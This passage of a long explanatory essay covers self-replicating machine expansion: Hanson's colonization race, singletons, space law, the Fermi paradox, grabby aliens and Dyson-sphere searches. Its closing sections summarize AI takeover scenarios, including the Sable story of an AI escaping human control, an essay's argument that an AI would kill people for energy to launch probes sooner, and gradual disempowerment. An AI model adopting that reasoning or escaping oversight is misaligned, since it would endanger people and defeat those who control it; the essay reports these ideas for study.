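Hanson inferred that settlers would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth here slowed. A central authority would start losing its power to punish them at the same time, so to control the race it would have to set its terms before most of them left. Moravec's Exes would be easier to police at first, because a signal crosses the planetary part of the solar system in hours.

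### Catching the sooners

Hanson and Wei Dai discussed enforcement on a mailing list in March 1998, a few days after Hanson announced his paper. Dai asked what would happen if colonists could enforce property rights in empty systems, and he accepted that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Hanson replied that colonists without property rights already move as fast as they can, so any rule that had an effect would slow them down. "Sooners", a word first used for settlers who entered Oklahoma before the government opened the land in 1889, could then get ahead of the colonists who obeyed the rule.

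According to Hanson, the resources needed to catch sooners grow roughly exponentially with the sooners' lead. If half the seeds still in flight fail in each light-year, as in the earlier example, enforcers who must make a single hop ten light-years longer need about a thousand times as many seeds.

Dai imagined colonists punishing violators without chasing them, by stigmatizing their descendants and attacking those descendants wherever they met them. Hanson answered that colonists would have to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove it came from a lawful colony, and that sooners who stayed ahead might not care. Proving descent looks manageable, since a colony could give each seed a cryptographic signature. The sooners' indifference is a more serious problem, because they could have built up their defences by the time lawful neighbours surrounded them.

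Dai also thought that relatives might respect one another's claims across large stretches of the front. Hanson agreed that common ancestry could make enforcement easier within a region, but a region that held back would still risk falling behind its neighbours.

Dai wrote that if property rights were perfect, the colonists could divide up space before leaving home, and each could settle its share at its own pace. Hanson conceded that his method, which uses selection to predict behaviour without knowing what anyone wants, would not work in that case. Secure owners would act on their values, and he was not sure how to predict those.

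### One authority at the top

Perfect property rights over many light-years would require something like a *singleton*. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. So could a moral code whose followers favour one another, if it had enough followers that everyone else gained by joining. Dai's stigma on sooners would work in much the same way.

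Bostrom says a singleton could solve problems such as a colonization race that burns up the "cosmic commons." But by his definition, a government that rules all of Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach. So a singleton could lose that status by launching even one colony it did not control.

Because orders from home would arrive years or centuries late, the singleton would have to build its policy into the seeds before launch. Hanson describes the extreme case, in which a stable central government gives all colonists nearly the same personality for a million years. Each colonist also works to prevent deviation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If they all wanted slow colonization, it would be slow. This arrangement avoids much of the problem of light-speed delay, because each colony enforces the policy locally.

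The policy must be right before it is copied, because builders who cannot reliably give one machine the goals they intend would send the same mistake to every star. Copying a policy accurately is much easier than specifying it. Suppose a seed carries a trillion bits of instructions, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any copy. A single copy would contain about a million errors. If the seed carries seven copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, and the errors are independent, a mistake gets through about once in 30 billion generations.

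Machines may misinterpret an instruction even if they copy it exactly. Moravec expected machines to redesign themselves repeatedly, and a redesigned machine may apply an old instruction to things its writers never imagined. A biased message from a neighbour might also lead a colony to reinterpret its orders without any change to its code. Colonies could compare their decisions as well as their code, but they would miss mistakes caused by a flaw they all shared.

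A rule across a whole galaxy would have to be extremely reliable. With 100 billion colonies, even a one-in-a-billion chance that each would defect would produce about a hundred defectors. Most of them would be in the interior, where loyal neighbours already hold the surrounding systems. A defector at the frontier is more dangerous, especially if the singleton has ordered everyone to stop, because all the space ahead is then open to it. If the loyal colonies are advancing at nearly the maximum speed, a defector can gain on them only slowly.

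Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international institutions, and to technologies such as surveillance and lie detection. But he warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A badly run country may lose people to its neighbours or copy their reforms, but a bad singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever.

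### Choice or competition

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats the colonization race as one case of a more general problem. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though humanity never decided on it.

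Assadi thinks people may underrate such pressures because modern technology changes too quickly for selection to finish. If technology stopped improving, one set of practices could keep its advantage long enough to displace the rest. Hanson's frontier would favour this because it has mature technology and many generations of settlers.

According to Assadi, an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He turns this into a lower bound:

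P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative values of 50, 60 and 60 percent, the bound is 18 percent. Getting it below 1 percent with equal confidence in all three conditions would require being about 78 percent sure of each, given that the ones before it had failed. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to restrain anyone. Assadi also notes that extinction or an AI takeover beforehand would lower the overall figure.

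He doubts that a world government would last long enough, because even one that ruled for a million years would last for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. But a million years might be long enough to control the race between stars. A front moving at a quarter of the speed of light crosses the galaxy in about 400,000 years, so such a government could supervise the settlement of every system before it fell. If settled systems are easy to defend, the way it divided them up might then outlast it.

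People have sometimes coordinated without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rota. Each fisher could see whether somebody else was in the wrong place, but colonists ten light-years apart would not learn of a violation for ten years.

Assadi considers "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. The rivals would have to trust the shared software, which could be hard. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote code for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked innocent but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Treaty bots sent to other stars would need much better checks, because nobody could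 recall them in time.

A defensive advantage is the weakest of Assadi's three conditions as a way to stop a land rush. He reasons that well-protected groups could ignore their competitors and live as they pleased, like hunter-gatherers on remote islands once did. But strong defences protect only the systems a group already holds, not the empty ones it hopes to settle later. If the first owner can keep a system forever, arriving early becomes even more valuable. Strong defence could still end the pressure once every system had been claimed.

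Assadi also warns that a push for world government could bring about a global tyranny, which could stagnate without falling behind anyone because it would have no outside rivals. He thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising.

### What the law says now

Space already has some multilateral rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Common Wealth's *Star Wars* quotes, calls space "the province of all mankind" and gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation". Lawyers disagree about whether the ban applies to private companies and whether it covers the material in a celestial body as well as its territory.

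Several governments have adopted the reading that favours mining. O'Brien reports in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* that the United States, Japan and Luxembourg have passed laws giving their nationals property rights in the resources they extract. The signatories of the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation".

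The distinction works for a company that digs up a few tonnes of ice and leaves the crater unowned, but not for a machine that turns a whole asteroid into copies of itself. The machine would own everything it had removed, and none of the asteroid would be left. The Belfer Center (2025) partly blames the treaty's age for such gaps. Governments wrote it when only three countries had launched satellites, and they left important terms undefined. The treaty makes states responsible for their companies in space, but one of Moravec's orphaned divisions would have no government to take responsibility for it.

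A United Nations working group is considering rules for space resources. According to The Space Treaty Project, the group began in 2022 with a five-year mission that includes developing possible "international governance instruments". Any such instrument would still need states willing to enforce it.

### Could the first mover take most of it?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that governments may need such rules soon, because AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an industry in space could become far larger than any on the planet. A country or company that reached those resources first might come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer. The paper cites the precedent of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s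 and 1900, partly through better military technology, and is still more powerful because of that land.

The size of the advantage depends on the doubling time. Suppose two industries grow at the same rate and keep doubling until they have used up everything within reach. If the doubling time is T and the leader starts L years earlier, its share is

2^(L/T) / (1 + 2^(L/T))

If industry doubles every year, a two-year lead gives the leader 80 percent of the total, and a five-year lead gives it 97 percent. If industry doubles every five years, a two-year lead gives it only 57 percent. These figures assume that the follower can neither copy a faster method nor interfere. If growth speeds up as an industry gets larger, even a short lead becomes more valuable.

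A Forethought podcast episode lists further advantages for whoever industrializes space first. Good orbital slots are scarce, early arrivals get more chances to improve their designs, and machines made in space don't have to be launched from Earth. Its participants also discuss whether these prospects could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happened.

In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader guessed that industry on Earth could still grow by so many orders of magnitude that the leader would become dominant without leaving the planet. The essay's author replied that a leader might also shut others out of space, or start an industrial explosion there that continued after Earth had reached its limits. If the reader is right, an agreement that covered only space would come too late to stop one power from dominating.

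In *How to make the future better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues for delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. He also recommends preventing any single country from becoming dominant, for example by developing advanced AI through a multilateral project. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that delay alone may not be practical, because it might require more agreement than governments can reach while companies and militaries want to press ahead. It recommends instead deciding in advance how to allocate property, resolve disputes and restrict weapons.

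An early agreement has a good chance of attracting support while nobody knows who will lead. Forethought also argues that clear law could help even without a world police force, since other countries would be more likely to intervene against an obviously illegal grab while they still could. This period is a smaller version of Hanson's crucial era, and with yearly doubling it might last only a few years. An agreement dividing the stars in advance would be much harder to enforce than one dividing the solar system, unless the parties built it into every seed.

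### Why almost any goal calls for more matter

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced machines would want territory whatever their final goals were. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so a machine that plays chess, proves theorems or cures diseases can usually do more of it with more resources. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists acquiring resources among several *instrumental goals* that an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal. If this argument is right, rules matter more than they would for machines with little interest in territory.

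Even a modest goal may leave a machine with an incentive to acquire more resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra computers to check its count and extra defences to protect the result. Builders might avoid this by making the machine stop once success was likely enough, or by giving it a goal that takes the side effects of its work into account. The argument therefore shows that many possible goals would give a machine a reason to acquire resources, but not that every machine must have one.

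*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that advanced AIs might lose interest in the race because the benefit of material resources rises only with their logarithm. Each doubling then adds the same amount however rich the owner is, so cooperation should become more attractive as wealth grows. The paper's evidence includes signs that people have become less violent and prejudiced. This is weak evidence about machines, whose wants may not level off as people's do. Assadi points out that the relation between wealth and satisfaction is a contingent fact about human psychology.

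Diminishing returns may not keep even a contented civilization at home, because launching a seed takes so little of a star's output. Going from one star to 100 billion would still double its number of stars about 37 times. Even if nearly every civilization were contented, the selection argument against Sagan and Newman would still apply, and a few expanders that nobody stopped could occupy the frontier.

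### Efficiency instead of empire

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in *Against the Empire* (2008) that advanced civilizations would try to optimize what they have instead of enlarging it. He contrasted a sprawling empire with a compact "city-state" that does nearly everything by computation. Beyond a certain size, more territory would reduce efficiency because signals take longer to cross it, links between its parts carry too little information, and noise builds up. A civilization that valued efficiency above all would therefore limit its own growth.

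The delays give any single mind a good reason to stay small, but they do much less to limit the number of minds. A civilization could build a second city-state around another star without enlarging or slowing the first.

Hanson replied to Ćirković that somebody would have to enforce such restraint. If some citizens preferred expansion, the efficient majority would have to stop them for as long as anyone could leave, and a civilization able to do that already has the strong coordination that Hanson's model leaves out. In the later discussion, Hanson agreed that creatures who wanted as much local computation as possible would probably stay near their star, but he couldn't imagine virtual worlds being so consistently seductive that they prevented any colonization for a million years.

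Another contributor to the book containing Hanson's chapter suggested that minds that stayed at home would eventually outgrow their own star and import deuterium and carbon from the giant planets of nearby systems. Machines would still spread to those systems to mine them, so a preference for staying home would affect where the thinking happened more than who took the matter.

The futurist John Smart goes further than Ćirković. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), he argues that complex systems have tended to use space, time, energy and matter more and more densely, from galaxies to living cells to brains and computer chips. He expects advanced civilizations to continue this trend until their computers approach the density of black holes, and to lose interest in outer space. He also thinks they would avoid spreading their ways elsewhere, because that would reduce the variety of what other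 civilizations could discover.

Chips are a small-scale test of the trend. They have become enormously denser, but the industry that uses them has also expanded, and one company now plans to put data centres in orbit. Greater density has made computing more useful, so people have built more of it.

Black holes could still give machines a strong reason to gather in one place. The maximum information a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so merging two equal ones would double their combined capacity. If machines could ever use that capacity, Hanson's assumption that neighbouring oases gain little by pooling their resources would fail. But a civilization that wanted the largest possible black hole would also want to collect matter from other stars. Smart's conclusion requires nearly every civilization, and nearly all its members, to turn inward, which is a stronger claim than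 the trend can support.

### Expansion without a race

A single ruler could prevent a race and still fill the galaxy. Omohundro argues that more matter would help a machine pursue nearly any goal, which applies to a single ruler as much as to competing machines. With no rivals, it could launch fewer seeds, use slower ships and leave most resources intact until it had a good use for them. It might still hurry if it disliked waiting, or if distant galaxies were moving out of reach.

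Even a single ruler that wanted to leave the stars alone might send machines to them. A defector could grow unnoticed in an empty system, and keeping a small guard post in each would take far fewer resources than a war against an established rival. The guards would have to settle, build and copy themselves, so a policy of preventing expansion could itself create an expanding wave of machines.

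## Why no such expansion has been seen in the sky

An expanding wave of machines should be hard to miss, whether it began as a race or under a single ruler, and other civilizations have had plenty of time to start one. Ellery (2022) says in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the average star in the galaxy's habitable zone is 1.8 billion years older than the sun. A wave moving at a quarter of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 400,000 years. If machine expansion is feasible and even a few civilizations attempt it, one of them should have reached the solar system long before people evolved. The puzzle of why none did is called the *Fermi paradox*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

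In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart listed four possible explanations for why no other civilization has reached us: travel between stars is impossible, they choose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and left. He thought all four were weak and concluded that there are no other civilizations in the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-replicating machines. A civilization would have to build only one probe, which would copy itself from local material at each star. Tipler estimated that filling the galaxy would take 300 million years, according to the reference site daviddarling.info. That is how long it takes to cross 100,000 light-years at 100 kilometres a second, so the argument does not depend on fast ships. His *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) still relied on the fact that "they aren't here".

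In 1982, *Physics Today* printed readers' replies to Tipler under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The radio astronomer Frank Drake doubted that anyone would pay for a result 100,000 years away. A probe fast enough to achieve something within about a century would need 10^22 joules, which he compared to a hundred years of American energy production. But the sun emits that much in under 30 microseconds, so the energy requirement would deter a civilization like ours much more than one with solar collectors in space. Another reader, Jonathan Katz, objected that nobody had shown that a machine can turn "rocks into rockets". His objection is better than Drake's because nobody has yet demonstrated full closure.

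### Why one exception is enough

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. They argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves, and that the careful ones that survive would recognize the danger of replicators and suppress them. As Kipping recounts in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), they also suggested that some civilizations build machines to hunt replicators, and that visitors may have bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here.

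An explanation based on restraint works only if every civilization holds back. Suppose each one independently has a 99 percent chance of never launching a replicator. The probability that all of them hold back is about 90 percent for ten civilizations, but only about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Kipping cites the term "monocultural fallacy" for relying on such uniform behaviour. Restraint is a plausible explanation if only a few civilizations have ever existed, but then their scarcity explains most of the silence.

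Suppression avoids this problem, because a single careful civilization could stop all the others. But it would need machines near every star where a replicator might appear, and those machines would have had to spread through the galaxy first. They could be few and small enough to escape notice. It is harder to believe that a civilization deliberately preserved the Milky Way, because neighbouring galaxies look much the same, and it would have had to leave those alone too.

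### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from dead matter to an expanding civilization, including the right kind of star system, the first reproducing molecule, complex cells, sex, tool-using animals with big brains, and finally the "colonization explosion". None of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such a civilization, so at least one step must be very improbable. Together the improbable steps form the *Great Filter*. No single step has to be nearly impossible, since seven steps with a chance of one in a thousand each would reduce a billion trillion stars to about one success.

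If the filter lies in the past, Moravec's scenario is still possible, and our descendants could be the first to carry it out in this part of the universe. If it lies ahead, something almost always stops civilizations at our stage before they expand. Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news, because the more easily life reaches our level, the more of the filter must still be ahead.

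Hanson looked for past hard steps in the timing of evolution, and used lock-picking to explain the method. Suppose someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success is very unlikely, but in the rare cases where all five open in time, the last three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Long, roughly equal gaps in Earth's history would therefore be a sign of hard steps. Hanson found about five such gaps in the fossil record. He admitted that some of the transitions coincide with changes in the environment, such as the rise of oxygen, which could have set their timing instead.

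### How few launches would fill the universe

Tipler's argument also applies beyond the galaxy, because machines that can cross the Milky Way in a cosmically short time could go on to others. The physicist S. Jay Olson worked this out in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* and later papers. If expansions start at random places and times, the share of space that none of them has reached is

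e^(−N)

where N is the average number of expansions that would have reached any given place by now. To find N, Olson takes each past moment, multiplies the rate at which expansions were starting by the volume from which a front could have arrived since, and adds up the results. The volume calculation has to allow for the expansion of the universe, which slows every front's progress between galaxies.

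Olson used this model in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015). It assumes that all expanders behave alike and that matter is evenly spread. Its results are compatible either with expanders that exist but can't be observed or with no expanders.

Kipping reduces the model to three quantities: how often a galaxy launches an expansion, how fast the front moves, and when the earliest launch could have happened. If launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and fronts move at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. If they began at 7.3 billion years, with fronts moving at the same speed, it takes one per 240,000 galaxies. With the earlier start and fronts moving at nearly the speed of light, one per billion is enough, because the required launch rate falls with the cube of the speed.

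N is also proportional to the launch rate, so a tenfold increase in launches raises the filled share from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. The universe is partly full only within a narrow range of launch rates. Below that range it is nearly empty, and above it nearly full.

People could only have evolved in a region that no front had reached, so our existence alone is weak evidence that almost nobody launches or that the universe is mostly empty. Kipping concedes that even a universe 99.9 percent full would have gaps, and that any observers like us would find themselves in one. Some philosophers also give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. Kipping finds that this rule favours a universe about 63 percent full, where civilizations arise often but still have room to do so. There is no agreement on whether this rule is right, so stronger evidence has to come from what we can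 see.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson returned to the subject in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which models what he calls *grabby* civilizations. These expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they take, keep it until they meet one another, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising inside it.

The model starts from the question of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the sun, some about two thousand times as long. If life must pass n hard steps, the chance of finishing by time t rises as tⁿ, so with six steps a planet that has twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. Most civilizations should then appear around small stars in the very distant future. Grabby civilizations would explain our early date, because once they have filled the universe,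 no other civilization can arise in empty space.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power n** comes from Earth's history. Hard steps should divide the planet's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years into roughly equal parts. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four steps, while the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six, with a range of 3 to 12.
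- **The birth rate** comes from today's date. Our descendants might found a grabby civilization fairly soon, so the model treats the present as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin.
- **The speed** comes from the empty sky. Of all the civilizations whose first light has had time to reach us, the share whose front has also arrived is (v/c)³. At half the speed of light this is one in eight, so most of them would still be on their way and in plain view. At 0.99c, 97 percent would already be here, and nobody would be left to look. An observer who sees none should therefore infer that fronts are fast.

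With these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants, if they expand too, would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The bleak part of the model is that a fast front arrives soon after its first light. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a 2021 blog post about this *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

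The model also gives little hope of finding quiet civilizations nearby. There would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one before we could expect even one other civilization in the history of our galaxy. If the ratio were that high, humanity would probably fail to expand too.

Critics have mostly challenged the hard-steps model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that conditions on Earth may have delayed intelligence, and that its evolution was more predictable than the model assumes. If so, the estimate of n fails and humanity may not be early, which removes the main reason to believe in grabby civilizations. But intelligent life would then be more common, making it even harder to explain why we see no sign of it.

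The puzzle about our date also depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. Barta lists three kinds that figure in Hanson's argument: those from planets of short-lived yellow stars, those from planets of long-lived red dwarfs, and those belonging to grabby civilizations. If members of grabby civilizations count, they probably far outnumber everyone else, so it is surprising that we are not among them. The model avoids this problem by comparing us only with civilizations that arise in empty space, which is a reasonable choice but not one the data require.

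Hanson and colleagues allow that grabby civilizations may be hard to see, in which case the estimate of their speed fails. These civilizations could then be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might find the borders of their territory as large, faint circles in the sky.

### Fronts that left little behind

A front might already have passed through the solar system and left little for us to notice. In Hanson's burnt-over region, for example, a visitor would find abandoned mines and an intact sun. But any settlers who stayed behind would have had millions or billions of years to repopulate the region.

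*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could have spread quietly, so the absence of conspicuous civilizations is evidence only against conspicuous ones. Ellery argued four years earlier that a self-replicating machine needs a fairly large industrial plant, which would be hard to hide and would leave mining waste, including unusual amounts of certain clays. He recommends looking for such evidence in the asteroids. Spacecraft have mapped the Moon at half a metre per pixel and found no artefacts, but lava tubes remain unexplored. Finding human-sized objects on the 10,000 or so most promising asteroids would require images about five times as sharp.

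Expansion could also be patchy. In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, some colonies send out ships and others never do, which leaves unsettled pockets behind the colonies that don't. Ellery thinks this model fits settlers with changing cultures better than replicators, which would visit every star for its material.

Quiet or patchy expansion would be consistent with a weaker version of Moravec's scenario, but not with the full one. In the full version, the wave would have rebuilt everything it reached into computers, including Jupiter.

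### Machines that break down or eat each other

Another explanation counts against the scenario itself, because it implies that replicators would fail wherever anyone built them. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that no machine makes its parts with perfect accuracy, and that slightly faulty parts then make faultier ones. He finds that, with limited resources and lifespans, even the best probe design always ends in a runaway build-up of errors, so each civilization would have only a small sphere of probes around it. The explanation does not require every civilization to choose not to expand, because the same errors would limit any that tried.

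Living cells are a serious problem for Kowald's conclusion. They also copy themselves with imperfect parts, yet they have lasted for billions of years because the faulty ones die out and the rest replace them. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years takes about 10,000 generations, which a bacterium that divides every hour completes in 14 months. Probes that tested their offspring, or lost the bad ones, should also be able to keep copying themselves. Kowald's argument applies more strongly to a thin line of probes with few copies at each stop.

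The idea that replicators would turn on one another goes back at least to the 1982 *Physics Today* letters, in which three readers argued that some machines would eventually stop recognizing their own kind and use them as raw material. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with equations that ecologists use for animals. In their simplest form, with x prey and y predators,

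growth of prey = ax − bxy

growth of predators = cxy − dy

Prey multiply at rate a and die when they meet predators, at a rate set by b. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by c, and otherwise die off at rate d. The populations balance at x = d/c prey and y = a/b predators, both above zero. Better hunters leave fewer prey, but they starve before eating them all.

Forgan let predator and prey probes travel between stars in the galaxy's habitable zone. He found many stable outcomes with large numbers of prey, which sometimes outnumbered the predators. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticized some of his assumptions but also concluded that predators cannot resolve the Fermi paradox. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* adds that predators would have to eat probes almost as fast as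 the probes reproduce just to slow their growth noticeably. Even if predators caught every probe, the galaxy would still be full of predators. In 1998 Hanson asked why such machines would not also settle the systems they visited, since that would give them more probes and deny resources to their rivals.

### Looking for waste heat

Computers that use a star's light must release that energy as heat, so astronomers can search for machine civilizations without guessing how they communicate. The largest search of other galaxies used images from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that none of the roughly 100,000 galaxies it covered appeared to turn more than 85 percent of its starlight into heat. About fifty gave off enough infrared that the share could be above 50 percent, but dust warmed by young stars can produce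 the same glow.

This is good evidence that no wave has completely converted any of those galaxies, but much weaker evidence about the universe as a whole. If each expanding civilization ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies, as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the entire sample could lie in one gap between civilizations.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searches for partial swarms around single stars. In 2024 it picked out seven candidates from about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven are red dwarfs (small, cool stars), and 7 to 17 percent of each one's light seemed to come out as infrared. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these showed no obvious signs of youth.

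Astronomers soon began to rule out the candidates. In 2024, Tongtian Ren and colleagues found radio sources near three of them. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) showed that the source near candidate G is the active core of a distant galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star. Dust in such galaxies absorbs visible light and glows in infrared. WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had merged the galaxy's light with the star's.

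By 2026 the project had three more candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the infrared came from each star's position. It found strong evidence of background objects for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for H and J. D, E, F and I showed no obvious sign of contamination.

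Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then ruled out D and E as candidates. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that each star has a background galaxy about one arcsecond away. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 percent of the light attributed to it in the WISE data. A swarm of collectors would have been far too close to the star for Webb to separate the two. F and I are the only candidates for which neither study reports evidence of a background galaxy, but this is weak evidence that they lack one, because the position check had also found nothing wrong with D.

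Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 search underestimated the number of false alarms from background galaxies. About 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The project applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But some of those stars were detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look bright. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 false alarms. That figure is too high, since other checks would have caught many of these galaxies, but chance alignments could still easily account for every candidate.

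The search therefore found no confirmed swarm among five million nearby stars. It would probably have missed a swarm that caught only 1 percent of a star's light, though even that would be a vast industry. It could also have missed a complete shell, because it began with stars seen in visible light and such a shell would hide its star. A shell at 6 kelvin, the best temperature for erasing bits, would radiate mostly at wavelengths about twenty times longer than any that WISE could detect.

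Surveys of other galaxies are also limited because they show the past. Light from a galaxy 100 million light-years away left it 100 million years ago, and a front moving at a quarter of the speed of light could have crossed that galaxy within half a million years after the light left.

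## What would happen to people, and whether it would be a loss

Astronomers have found no wave of machines, so Moravec could only reason about what one would mean for humanity. He argued that people would first live comfortably on the machines' earnings, then lose control of the machines and the Earth, and finally carry on as simulations. He considered this whole sequence a good outcome.

### Retirement from birth

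Moravec expected that once robots did nearly all the work, people would no longer earn wages and money would collect with the owners of the robot companies. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. He expected the majority to vote to tax the companies, pay the money out as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. His models were Switzerland and the Gulf oil states, which had spread new wealth among their citizens within a generation.

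Other protections would keep the companies obedient. Each company's software would contain all of corporate law, including human rights, so that the company had no desire to cheat. If an accident or human malice still produced an outlaw company, "police" clauses would make the lawful companies cut off its supplies or attack it together. Antitrust rules would split any company that grew too large.

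Corporate law would not bind people who turned themselves into robots. Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, strength and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up the pension, the vote and police protection, and leave the planet with enough money to settle in space. Voters might let emigrants leave behind a copy of themselves, altered so that it preferred to stay.

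Under Moravec's plan, only humans could vote. He had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because builders could design a robot to enjoy it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) objects to such arrangements by imagining Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's. Emma seems to have the same interest as anyone else in shaping the rules she lives under, yet she cannot vote, own property or sign contracts. Making her enjoy this would not clearly answer the objection, since her makers would have chosen what she enjoys. Moravec's plan may therefore wrong the machines, but it protects people, who would soon be a small minority if machines that can copy themselves had votes.

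### How people lose the Earth

Platt objected that the system of laws and police still seemed unstable, and Moravec agreed that it was. Everything would depend on how well people wrote the laws, and he expected writing them to occupy the best minds of the century.

Even good laws would not reach far into space. Once some company divisions had lost their owners and become free, they would develop faster than Earth's taxed and regulated machines. If industry in space doubled every year and Earth's defenders doubled theirs every two years, the free machines would gain a thousandfold advantage in twenty years. The rule of exile adds to the danger by sending the most ambitious people into space with no built-in laws.

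Moravec told Platt that the free machines would eventually want the Earth for themselves, and added, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He thought the takeover would be "swift and painless", because people would not realize what had happened to them. Superior technology could explain the speed, but a painless end would also require luck or some concern for the victims. In the 1997 essay, Moravec calls the robots that defend the Earth helpless, because the wave converts the matter they are made of.

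Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe a similar end in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but it comes much sooner and people get no long retirement first. The book includes a story, summarized in SuperSummary's guide, about Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic trains in the near future. Sable escapes human control, uses the Earth as raw material and then spreads to other stars.

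Sable would not need to hate people to kill them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the book's website, argues that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a more specific motive. By its author's rough recollection, burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, a figure that is about right for land. Cosmic expansion carries roughly one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, or a little under one galaxy. If the extra energy let a machine launch its probes ten days earlier, it would gain about two billion stars on average, and a machine that valued stars and not people would consider that worth killing them for.

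### Owners and voters whom nobody needs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without any machine rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because both depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. If machines generate the tax revenue, run the offices and do the policing, a government can ignore its citizens with few consequences. Elections might continue while the real decisions were made elsewhere. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not, so each would be under pressure to hand more control to machines.

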